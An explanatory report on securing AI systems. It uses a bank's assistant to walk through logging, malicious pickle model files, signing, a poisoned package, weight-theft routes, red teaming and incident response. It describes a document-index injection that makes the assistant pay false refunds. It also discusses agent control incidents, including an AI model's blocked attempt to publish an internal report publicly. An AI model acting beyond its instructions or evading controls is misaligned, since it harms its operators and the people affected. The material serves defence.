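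For each significant action, CoSAI wants the logs to record the agent, the user, the action, whether it was allowed or refused, the reason, and the version of the policy that applied. A shared reference number links all the events in one task, even if several agents took part. With these records, an investigator could tell whether the assistant paid a false refund because a rule was missing, because an employee approved it, or because someone used a stolen token. The bank should store the logs where the agent cannot edit or delete them, since an attacker who controlled the agent could otherwise erase the evidence.

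## Controls on infrastructure

An intruder who controls the servers holding a bank's refund rules and logs can switch off the rules and erase the logs. Most of the protection at this level is the same as for any other business system. Administrators install patches, require a second login factor, divide the network so that an intruder can't move freely, and lock the data centre. Google advises organisations to take these measures before dealing with the risks that AI adds.

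Attackers still get in where someone has neglected basic security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how thieves might copy the most capable models, cites the breach of the password manager LastPass. It began when attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after the software's maker had released a fix.

AI models run on accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once, and cloud companies often rent parts of one machine to several customers. A flaw in the shared driver software could let one customer read another's data. A training cluster links thousands of accelerators, and the software that coordinates them often trusts any machine on the same network. The software that serves models is new, changes quickly and processes text from strangers on the machines that hold the weights. Model hubs let anyone upload a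 file that thousands of organisations may then run.

Google lists four infrastructure controls: an inventory of models and data, limits on internal access to them, integrity checks, and tools that are secure by default. It assigns these controls to model consumers only if they store models. They would therefore apply to the bank if it also downloaded a small open model to sort complaint letters and ran it on its own servers.

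### How a model file can run code

Many models come in files made with pickle, Python's built-in method of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and the loading program carries them out in order. For an honest model, they work roughly like this:

1. Find the function that builds a table of numbers.
2. Read the table's dimensions and contents.
3. Call the function with that information and keep the result in memory.

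The format does not restrict the first step to functions that build tables. An attacker can name the function that runs operating-system commands and supply a command that downloads a malicious program. The loader then runs that command with all the permissions of the account that opened the file, before the model has been given any letters to sort. The rest of the file can still load a working model, so the bank may not notice the attack.

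Safetensors, a format from the model hub Hugging Face, contains no instructions for the loader to run. The file begins with a header that lists each table's name, number type, dimensions and position, and the rest is raw numbers. The loader checks that the positions make sense and copies the numbers into memory. It never calls a function named in the file, so an attacker has nowhere to put a command. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the loader, but the loader does much less than one that runs instructions and is easier to check.

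PyTorch, a widely used framework, still reads pickle files, but since version 2.6 it has by default let them call only a limited set of functions. Hubs also scan uploads for dangerous functions, but scanning is the weaker defence because an attacker needs only one that the scanner misses.

A safe format such as safetensors protects only the loading of the weights. Some models come with their own Python code, which the user has to agree to run, and a data scientist in a hurry may agree without reading it. Poisoned weights also load normally from a safetensors file.

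### Signing a model and checking the signature

The bank also needs to know that the model file came from the developer it trusts. A checksum on the download page doesn't prove this, because an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the checksum too. A signature is harder to fake because it requires a private key that the developer keeps elsewhere.

To sign a model, the developer hashes every file in the model's folder, including the settings and any code, and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. The developer signs the manifest with a private key and publishes the signature with the model. Some signing services replace the long-lived key with a certificate that lasts only minutes and is tied to a particular account, and they record each signature in a public log. The developer then has no permanent key to lose and can check the log for signatures it didn't make.

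Before loading the model, the bank's software does the following:

1. It checks that the signature matches the manifest and belongs to the developer the bank expects.
2. It hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.
3. It rejects the model if a file is missing, altered or not on the list.
4. It checks that this is the version the bank approved.
5. It loads the same copy it has just checked.

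An attacker can sign a malicious model with their own key, so checking only that the signature is valid would not stop them. The fourth step prevents an attacker from supplying a genuine but old version with a known flaw. The fifth step matters if the files are on a shared drive, where someone could swap them after they are checked but before they are loaded.

As with a signed dataset, the signature can't show that the developer's work was sound. Provenance records help somewhat by showing which build process produced a file and from which source code. SLSA, a framework for such records, has levels of increasing strictness. In its plan for resisting state-backed attackers, RAND asks for the third level on all software. RAND's later lifecycle guide also includes signing and supply-chain checks at every stage.

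### A poisoned package

The bank's software consists largely of packages that other people wrote, even if the bank rents its model. LiteLLM is a popular open-source package that lets a program send requests to many model providers in a common format. It often runs as a gateway that holds an organisation's API keys for all those providers.

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. In the second version, it ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. PyPI blocked both versions within hours. LiteLLM's maintainers believed the attackers had obtained the project's publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner in its build process that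 had been compromised days earlier.

Both versions came from the official index under the right name, so checking the download address would not have helped. An organisation would have been safe if it had pinned its installations to an earlier version and its hash, or if it had waited a few days before adopting new releases, although waiting also delays security fixes. Blocking outgoing connections except to approved addresses might have stopped the stolen secrets from being sent out.

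The case also shows a gap in how Google assigns its controls. Google's list does not require secure AI tooling for a bank that only rents models, but such a bank may well run a gateway like LiteLLM, and a thief with its provider key could run up a large bill.

### Connections between components

The assistant's parts exchange questions, documents and refund requests over a network. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites, encrypts this traffic and detects changes to it. In ordinary TLS, only the server proves its identity with a certificate. The refund tool must also verify the caller's identity, so the bank should use mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates before either sends a request.

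Programmers sometimes skip this for a tool that runs on the same machine as the agent. A malicious web page open on that machine may be able to send requests to the tool, so the tool should check where each request comes from. The bank can also tie an access token to one connection, so that a thief who copies the token can't use it on another. If each refund request carries a number that the payments system accepts only once, an attacker who records a genuine request can't reuse it.

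A certificate proves that a program holds a certain key. The bank may have retired that program without revoking its certificate, so the caller should also check a current register of approved components. TLS doesn't filter messages by meaning, so it will encrypt and deliver a planted instruction like any other message.

### Confidential computing

Encryption usually protects data on a disk or in transit, but a processor has to decrypt the data to use it. An administrator of a cloud machine might then be able to copy a model's weights from memory. Confidential computing protects against this by having the processor encrypt the memory of one workload with a key that other software on the machine, including the cloud company's own, can't read.

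The owner of the weights still has to know that the distant machine really works this way. Attestation provides the evidence:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate key server.
2. The cloud machine starts the protected workload, and the processor hashes the software it has loaded. The hash is known as a measurement.
3. The key server sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
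4. The processor produces a report with the measurement, the random number and a public key that belongs to the workload. It signs the report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
5. The key server checks the signature, compares the measurement with a list of approved software, and rejects processors with outdated internal code.
6. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights' key so that only that workload can read it. The workload then decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

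The accelerator needs the same treatment because the weights are sent to it. It must supply its own report, and its link to the processor must be encrypted so that the weights are not exposed on the way.

Attestation identifies the software that started but provides little evidence of its quality. If the approved serving program has a flaw that lets a user download the weights, running it in protected memory will not prevent the download. Someone standing next to the machine may also learn secrets from its power use or timing. The owner also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

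The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting model weights. In mid-2024, RAND judged that it would soon be feasible but was not yet ready for production.

### Fewer people and smaller openings

A company that trains a model can't lock the weights away completely, because its servers use them for every answer and its researchers want to experiment with them. RAND recommends reducing the number of copies first. An organisation can't protect copies it can't locate, and a thief will choose the least protected one.

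The next step is to take direct access away from most staff. Researchers can test a model through a tool that sends it inputs and shows the results but doesn't let them open the weights file. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 included such tools and an end to permanent high-level access to weights. An engineer who needed access would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware device and get another employee's approval. The access would be temporary and cover as little as possible. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights so that an attempt to copy them would reveal an intrusion.

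Large model weights also take longer to steal, especially if hardware limits the rate at which data can leave the data centre. A thief inside the data centre who could send out a gigabyte per second would need about 17 minutes to copy a one-terabyte model. A hardware limit of 10 megabytes per second, enough for more than a million words of answers every second, would increase that to 28 hours. If the thief used only 1% of this capacity to avoid notice, the copy would take nearly four months. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut each of these times to a quarter, with some loss of quality.

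RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and get in the way of legitimate work. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others found that unnecessary or unrealistic.

### RAND's attack routes and five levels

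The 2024 RAND study concentrated on weights because they cost far more to produce than to use. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas someone who already had the weights could generate a thousand tokens for less than half a cent. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights had already leaked irreversibly.

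RAND interviewed 32 people from AI companies, government and the security industry, and identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Most of these methods had already succeeded in real attacks on other systems.

| Kind of route | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that lacks a published patch |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
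| Undermining access control | 4 | Using a backdoor hidden in a login product |
| Going round the main defences | 3 | Finding a less protected copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a malicious device in an office |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with code the organisation uses |
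| People | 5 | Bribing an employee or placing a job candidate |

The experts scored how likely each of five groups of attackers was to succeed with each route against an average technology company. Eight routes were probably out of reach for all but state-level attackers. RAND then defined a security level (SL) for each group and suggested measures for reaching it. Each level includes the measures from the levels below.

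| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Regular updates, multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
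| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a fully isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND said that nobody could reach SL5 at the time and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. SL5 is difficult to reach because customers must be able to use a commercial model over the internet while its weights stay inaccessible to attackers.

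The levels give companies and governments a common vocabulary, but they rest on expert judgement, and nobody had tested them against the kinds of attackers they cover. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND's list probably understates the danger, because several government experts told RAND that most state attacks they knew of had never become public.

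### What companies say they meet

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the methods that make models better and cheaper to train, and identifies 44 routes to this knowledge. An organisation can keep a terabyte of weights on a guarded server, but a researcher can reveal a training method in conversation. The most important defence is therefore to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. An organisation needs suitable protection for its weights first, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods. RAND's lifecycle guide is intended as a starting point for organisations of any kind, and ranks controls by how much they might reduce the threats on two published lists.

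The leading laboratories have adopted some of RAND's vocabulary without promising to meet RAND's upper security levels. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends "Security Level 2+" (SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminals) for models that could greatly help with weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and SL4 for models that can fully automate it. Google follows RAND's goals for each level rather than the specific measures, and may accept lower security if comparable models have weaker protection. The framework doesn't state which level Google's systems meet today.

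Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keep or improve its own "ASL-3" protections. Its safety roadmap says the aim is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". In May 2025 Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats that standard covers. The 2026 policy mentions RAND's SL4 only as a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to follow alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that if Anthropic met strict requirements and its competitors didn't, it might fall behind, which it thinks would make the world less safe.

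Critics can fairly reply that a stolen model is just as dangerous whatever other companies do. Anthropic plans a large round of security improvements by July 2027, but in May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks, a core part of SL5, would be feasible within one or two years. It also thought AI might automate much of AI research as early as 2027.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encrypted weights, approval by several people, rate-limited access and restricted outgoing connections. It cites an ISO 27001 certificate and SOC 2 audits, which show that outsiders have examined the security programme. Its security section doesn't name a RAND security level, so readers can't tell which attackers OpenAI expects to stop.

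*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. The companies' own documents don't contain enough detail to check this outside estimate. The commentary also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day of its limited release. Unauthorized use of a model is less serious than copying its weights, but SL3 is meant to cover suppliers and insiders, so the incident counts somewhat against the estimate.

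### Where general practice stops

Only five of RAND's 38 attack routes are specific to AI, and its first two security levels consist mostly of measures that any competent security team would recognise. A bank that rents its main model can therefore protect most of its own infrastructure with its existing staff and tools.

Those tools don't cover every threat. A vulnerability scanner can detect that the bank's serving software is out of date, but not that the weights contain a backdoor. A firewall that blocks large transfers won't stop a thief from using the model's ordinary answers to build an imitation. General security practice also has no ready-made way to keep a file secret from a determined state while using it to serve the public.

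The bank doesn't need to keep the weights of its complaint-sorting model secret, because anyone can download them. It should focus on checking the signature and patching the server instead. But if it fine-tunes the model on customers' letters, the new weights may contain traces of those letters, and the bank will need to guard them.

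## Capabilities that cut across the layers

Someone at the bank has to decide whether the assistant is safe enough to release, and someone has to investigate if money goes missing. Both jobs cover every layer, because a fault in any of them could cause the loss. Google therefore keeps eight controls outside its four groups. The assurance controls are red teaming, vulnerability management, threat detection and incident response. The governance controls are user policies, employee policies, product governance and risk governance. Google maps all of these to every risk except user policies, whose effect "will vary" and which only model consumers can implement.

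Mapping a control to every risk is accurate but doesn't help much with planning. For example, a red team with two free weeks can't tell from the mapping whether to attack the chat window or the document index first.

### Governance and accepted risk

Governance starts from the assistant's purpose, the laws that apply to it, test results and the risks that remain after the other controls are applied. For product governance, the bank checks the assistant against its security and privacy requirements before release. For risk governance, it lists the remaining risks, estimates their size and watches for changes. Policies and training cover everyday conduct, such as whether employees may paste customer records into the assistant.

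A risk assessment should end in a decision by a named person with the authority to make it. Suppose a bank wants its AI assistant to make goodwill payments of less than £50 without an employee's approval. Staff expect about 200 undeserved payments a year, averaging £40, which would cost £8,000. Having employees review every request would cost £30,000. The head of customer service accepts the risk for six months, and the bank records the estimate, the reason and the review date in its risk register.

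A bank has many such registers. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, describes how to combine them into one risk profile for the whole enterprise, so that senior leaders see technology risks alongside business objectives. A weakness that loses £8,000 through one assistant hardly matters to a bank, but it might if twenty assistants share it.

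Accepted risks often cause trouble because nobody revisits the estimate. The £8,000 figure is based only on undeserved payments to individual customers who exaggerate their complaints. It leaves out an attacker who triggers hundreds of payments in one night.

### Inventory and the AI bill of materials

An organisation can't test or repair a component it doesn't know about. To build an inventory, staff search code repositories, cloud accounts and supplier contracts, then record each component's version, owner and connections to other components. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable version of this list for one AI system. It adds models, datasets and their origins to the software packages listed in an ordinary software bill of materials. When news of the malicious LiteLLM releases broke, an organisation with such lists could have searched them for the two version numbers instead of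 asking every team.

Google classes inventory as an infrastructure control, links it to only three risks (data poisoning, model source tampering and model exfiltration) and assigns it to model consumers only if they store models. This mapping suits weights and datasets, which are stored files, but works poorly for the bank's rented assistant, which still has a system prompt, a document index, a refund tool and a model version that the provider may change. A bank that relied on the mapping could end up with no inventory, even though Google's description of the control covers all data, code and models used in AI applications.

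Credentials are also easy to leave out of an inventory. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, draws on his work leading the Amazon Web Services (AWS) team that helps customers with security incidents. He reports that the service accounts, keys and tokens that AI systems create never appear in responders' inventories. If an attacker takes over one of these credentials, responders can't tell what it gives access to or what will stop working when they revoke it. Saul recommends recording each credential's permissions, normal behaviour, human owner and business purpose.

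Inventory would therefore fit better beside the assurance controls, with each team maintaining its own part. Even a complete list soon goes out of date, because programmers connect new tools and providers update models. The bank can reduce this problem by having its software produce a new bill of materials at every release.

### Red teaming

A red team needs the inventory, a list of feared outcomes and written permission to attack. It chooses a goal, such as obtaining a refund that the bank doesn't owe, and looks for any route to it. It then reports attacks that others can repeat and the damage each could do. If the rules allow attacks only through the chat window, the team will miss attacks that use a stolen password for the document index.

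In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, describes AI red teaming as a "time-bound evaluation". Its results go out of date, so a report from March may not apply to the model that the provider installs in May. Findings can also go unread because nobody is responsible for fixing the problems they describe.

### Vulnerability management

Vulnerability management uses red-team findings, suppliers' warnings and the bill of materials to identify weaknesses. Staff rank the weaknesses, assign each one an owner, fix them and test the fixes. Google also expects continual checks for regressions, which are old faults that return after a change. The bank can save every successful attack on its assistant and run it again whenever someone changes the model, the system prompt, a filter or a tool.

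One failed attempt is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work, because a language model's answers vary. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row. The bank would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. A common mistake is to close the case when the original wording stops working, even though a paraphrase might still succeed.

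### NIST's proof about guardrails

The NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev says he has proved mathematically that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". The proof, which NIST announced in June 2026, appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025). The paper uses "guardrails" to mean policies, technical controls and monitoring in all four layers. Vassilev adapts the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement.

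The proof concerns a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. Consider all the prompts that a policy forbids. If prompts can have any length, there are infinitely many, because adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt produces a longer one. For a forbidden prompt *x* and a number *n*, let *T* be the statement:

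every program that outputs *x* is more than *n* bits long.

Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. *T* is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

Suppose the checker could verify *T* for some prompt, however large *n* is. A programmer could then write a program that tries every forbidden prompt with every possible proof until the checker accepts a proof of *T* for some prompt *x*, and then outputs *x*. The program has to contain *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, and a fixed amount of other code. If *n* is a million and the other code takes 100,000 bits, the program is about 100,020 bits long. But *T* rules out any program that short that outputs *x*. This is a contradiction, so once *n* is large enough, the checker can't verify *T* for any prompt, even though *T* is true of infinitely many.

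The argument requires a checker that never accepts a false statement and a program that can list the forbidden prompts. It also assumes that all of an AI system's decisions result from computation. The first version of the theorem allows unlimited prompt length and computing power, and it does not depend on the type of model.

However, *T* concerns the length of the programs that can produce a prompt, while a bank cares whether the prompt is harmful and whether a filter lets it through. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof lacks a step needed to show this. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt is a finite rule that no prompt can evade, though it would make the assistant useless.

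Vassilev's second version covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The search program has to contain the checker, so the checker's size matters here. A filter model with a billion 16-bit weights is about 16 billion bits, while a million-token prompt is only about 32 million bits. The contradiction would require *n* to exceed 16 billion, and *T* would then be false of every prompt within the limit. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem, since the checker can't verify a false statement, but it gives no information about which attacks get through.

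NIST concludes from the proof that organisations should stop treating security as something they can finish. It recommends constant red teaming, continual updates to guardrails, and preparations to limit damage and recover quickly. The proof does not show how to find a successful prompt, so defenders can still gain time by finding and blocking such prompts first. Vassilev's aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

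In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks got past all 12 defences tested, which supports this advice more directly than the proof does.

### Threat detection

The bank has to notice the attacks that get through. Threat detection compares logs with a picture of normal activity and produces alerts for someone to investigate. It often fails because the necessary log doesn't exist, and nobody can create it after an attack. Saul's list of records that customers commonly lack includes prompts and answers, model version history, searches of document indexes and traces of agents' decisions.

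Deleting logs too early has the same effect. If the bank usually takes 60 days to discover a fraud but deletes its logs after 30, it will lose the evidence in most cases. To limit the privacy risk, the bank could keep only a few fields, such as document identifiers and payment amounts, longer than the conversations.

There is also less agreement about what to monitor in AI systems than in ordinary software. In a March report on deployed AI systems, NIST (2026) records repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring methods.

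### One incident in four sets of records

Suppose an intruder steals the key that the bank's indexing software uses to update the document index. The intruder adds a page with a rule that any customer who mentions "the April letter" is due £45 as goodwill, then spreads the tip on social media. By morning the assistant has made 310 payments, worth £13,950. When the bank accepted the risk, it expected to lose less than that in a year.

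| Layer | Record | What investigators find | Link to the next record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Refund log | 310 payments of £45 | Conversation number |
| Model | Inputs, answers, filter scores and model version | The same passage in all 310 inputs, and no filter alerts | Passage identifier |
| Data | Index history and approved documents | A passage with no approved source, which the indexing account added at 01:52 | Account name and time |
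| Infrastructure | Login and network records | Use of that account's key at 01:51 from an unfamiliar address | |

An investigator who had only one of these records could draw the wrong conclusion. The refund log looks like a wave of dishonest customers. The model's inputs and answers suggest that the assistant correctly followed a bank policy. The index history suggests that a careless employee skipped the approval step. The login records show a stolen key but no loss. The bank needs shared identifiers and synchronized clocks to link these records. If it had saved only the assistant's answers, investigators could not trace the refunds back to the false page.

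AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* has seven elements, which AWS News Feed (2024) lists as access, infrastructure changes, AI changes, data store changes, invocation, private data and agency. With this list, the bank's investigators would look beyond the missing money and ask, for example, whether the intruder might also have changed the system prompt or used the key to read confidential documents.

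### Containing the damage

Incident response begins with an alert or a complaint. The responders confirm what happened, save the evidence, stop the attack, repair the system and record what they learned. They have to choose what to switch off, and Saul finds that organisations often improvise this choice. The response sometimes does more damage than the attacker, because stopping an agent halfway through a task can corrupt other systems' data and isolating a document index can take a whole service offline.

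Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) likewise warns that responders who can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than they need to. To avoid this, Saul recommends working out in advance what each component does for the business, how to contain it, what containment would cost and who may approve that cost.

The bank could first copy the index and logs, then cancel the stolen key and have employees handle all goodwill payments. It should cancel the key before deleting the false page, because otherwise the intruder could put the page back. The assistant could continue to give balances and opening hours while staff compared the rest of the index with the approved documents. Afterwards, the bank should add the attack to its regression tests and correct the £8,000 estimate in its risk register.

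### What NIST heard at its workshop

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026 and published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. More than 400 people took part (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). Raunak and Cihon opened it by proposing two categories (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). In an AI cybersecurity incident, someone compromises the security of an AI system. In an AI-induced incident, the use or malfunction of a system causes harm without such a compromise. The 310 payments would belong to the first category, but would belong to the second if the assistant had invented the goodwill offer on its own.

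NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) summarises talks by speakers who disagreed about how much existing incident response procedures need to change for AI. Saul argued that responding to AI incidents is the usual planning cycle with new assets and failures, not a new discipline. James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike said that traditional methods were not designed for AI infrastructure, which often leaves no logs. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, another security company, took a middle position, saying that the usual incident lifecycle still applies but agents expose a weakness in each phase.

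- Detection: some signs of an attack appear only in the model's reasoning.
- Containment: responders have to restrict what an agent may do, because cutting off part of the network may not stop it.
- Recovery: the organisation needs evidence for its governance process as well as a repaired system.
- Forensics: investigators can't reconstruct the agent's behaviour unless someone recorded the necessary conditions beforehand.

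The last weakness would affect the bank if it tried to replay one of the 310 conversations. The provider might have updated the model since, and even the same model can answer the same prompt differently. The bank would need the model version, its settings, the system prompt and the retrieved passages from that night.

Organisations also have trouble learning from each other's incidents. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University found that incident records often lack information about the system involved and rely on second-hand accounts. She proposed a federal database with mandatory disclosure and a way to report confidentially. Sean McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, added that it is hard to tell from isolated reports how likely an incident is to happen again.

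NIST's plans reflect many of these complaints and include updating SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, and doing more on evidence collection, information sharing and the duties of developers, deployers and users. The scope of the update is still uncertain. For instance, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asks what the guide should offer when only the attacker uses AI.

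### The October 2026 practices

In October 2026, NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). These voluntary practices concern "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or controls. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

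The 310 payments don't meet this definition, because an attacker steered the assistant. The agencies treat actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, whoever gave the instruction. They also define near-misses as events that create a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one. Claude's blocked attempt to publish an internal report on a public site would probably be a near-miss.

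The ten practices fall into five stages:

- Prepare: the operator limits the agent's access, builds ways to stop it quickly, defines levels of severity and rehearses the response.
- Detect: it monitors for unexpected activity, and tests and secures the monitoring systems themselves.
- Respond: it collects, keeps and analyses evidence, and shuts down the unwanted activity.
- Recover: it checks and strengthens containment before letting the agent resume.
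- Report: it coordinates with affected parties, notifies the government and shares information publicly.

Preparation and response can conflict. The agencies recommend running agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, which gives an agent fewer places to leave something behind. But deleting a temporary machine may delete the evidence, so the operator should send logs elsewhere while the agent runs. The agencies also want operators to assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. They allow AI systems to help with red teaming only where those systems couldn't harm critical systems if they exceeded their instructions.

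The reporting stage includes tasks with different purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes continuously sharing safety knowledge, which helps others prevent incidents, from sending formal notices to a designated authority. A company could do one well and neglect the other.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies ask operators to give outsiders a way to report incidents and to coordinate with those affected, but the practices are voluntary and addressed to the agent's operator. If another company's agent broke into the bank's systems, the bank would still need its own logs and response plan, and might have to discover the intrusion without a warning from the operator.

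## Who is responsible for which control

The bank wrote the refund tool and approves the documents in its index. The model belongs to the provider, which may rent its servers from a cloud company, and much of the software on all these machines comes from other firms. Each company can protect only its own part. For example, the provider has to check the model's weights for tampering, because the file never leaves its machines and the bank cannot inspect it.

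Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) describes similar confusion when companies first moved their systems to the cloud, over whether the cloud company or its customer was liable for a breach. The industry settled on a shared responsibility model. The cloud company secures the hardware and the software that divides it among customers, and each customer secures its own data, accounts, settings and applications. A customer has the most to secure when it rents bare machines (infrastructure as a service, or IaaS), less when it rents a platform for building applications (PaaS), and least when it rents a finished application (SaaS). Huang and Huang (2024), in *AI Organizational Responsibilities*, described a version for AI with three layers: platform, application and usage.

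### Google's two roles

SAIF has only two roles, model creator and model consumer, and Google specifies who can implement each of its 24 controls. Three are for creators only, six are for consumers only, and eleven can be implemented by both. The other four, the infrastructure controls, apply to consumers only if they store models. The bank therefore has 17 controls to consider for its rented assistant, or 21 if it also stores a model.

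Google doesn't divide the work for the eleven controls that both roles can implement, so the provider and the bank would still have to agree on who does what. The provider might filter inputs for questions about weapons while the bank needs a filter for false refund rules, and each could tick "input filtering" without knowing what the other's filter covers. Google also has no separate role for a cloud company or for a firm that supplies software for building agents.

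### CoSAI's roles and layers

CoSAI uses a longer list of roles in its risk map to record who owns each control and whom each risk affects. The map's introduction counts seven roles, but the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), approved on 26 May, has eight. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, has five in its AI Controls Matrix. The three schemes fit the bank's assistant roughly as follows:

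| Party | Google | CoSAI | CSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that trained the model | Model creator | Model provider | Model provider |
| Team that runs the model for users | No separate role | AI model serving | No separate role |
| Owner of the rented machines | No separate role | AI platform provider | Cloud service provider |
| Supplier of agent-building software | No separate role | Agentic platform and framework provider | Orchestrated service provider |
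| The bank's programmers | Model consumer | Application developer | Application provider |
| Staff who supply the documents | Model consumer | Data provider | No separate role |
| The bank's risk officers | Model consumer | AI system governance | AI customer |
| People who type questions | No separate role | AI system user | No separate role |

One company can hold several roles, as the bank does here. CoSAI places the roles in five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Requirements start in the business layer and pass down. If a regulator wants the bank to explain its payments, the application has to log each refund and the platform has to keep the logs long enough.

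The framework's main rule is that each component or activity should have "exactly one accountable party". In CoSAI's tables, the accountable party answers for the result, a responsible party does the work, and others may help. For example, the application developer is accountable for the security of connections to other systems, with help from the platform company and the agent software supplier.

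CoSAI gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses. The platform company is responsible for isolating its customers' processes from each other, and the application developer for filters and limits on data access. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access and having a response plan. Our bank would fill the last two roles. This division should help during an incident, because each party can start its own repairs before it is settled who was most at fault.

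Accountability for an agent's behaviour also depends on how independently it works, which CoSAI grades from L0 to L5. The user or organisation is accountable for an agent that acts only when a person starts each step. The application developer is accountable for an agent that needs approval for its plans (L2) or works under active supervision (L3). At L4 and L5, where people mostly step in for exceptions or review the results afterwards, the developer shares accountability with the supplier of the agent platform.

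The bank's assistant operates at more than one level. A refund over £50 waits for an employee, which is L2, but a small goodwill payment goes through at L3 or L4, depending on how closely staff are watching. CoSAI asks organisations to test human overrides every quarter at L2 and L3, and the emergency stop every month or after each deployment at L4 and L5. The bank would be wise to follow the stricter schedule, since the same assistant makes both kinds of payment.

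### The AI Controls Matrix

The Alliance released the first AI Controls Matrix (AICM) in July 2025 and version 1.1 in June 2026. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 control objectives in 18 domains, four objectives more than before. Seventeen of the domains come from the Alliance's older matrix for cloud computing, and model security is the addition. The Alliance doesn't sort the domains by layer, but most of them would count as cross-cutting:

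- Data: data security and privacy lifecycle management.
- Model: model security.
- Application: application and interface security.
- Infrastructure: datacentre security; infrastructure security; cryptography, encryption and key management; universal endpoint management.
- Cross-cutting: audit and assurance; business continuity and operational resilience; change control and configuration management; governance, risk and compliance; human resources; identity and access management; interoperability and portability; logging and monitoring; security incident management and forensics; supply chain management, transparency and accountability; threat and vulnerability management.

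The model security domain has only 13 controls, and much of the material on AI is in other domains. For example, the control against prompt injection is in the application domain, and one on the relevance of training data is in the data domain.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines the five roles. According to *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025), the matrix records who owns each control across the AI service stack, the control's type, the parts of the architecture and stages of the lifecycle it concerns, and the threats it addresses. Some controls have a single owner, while others are marked as shared.

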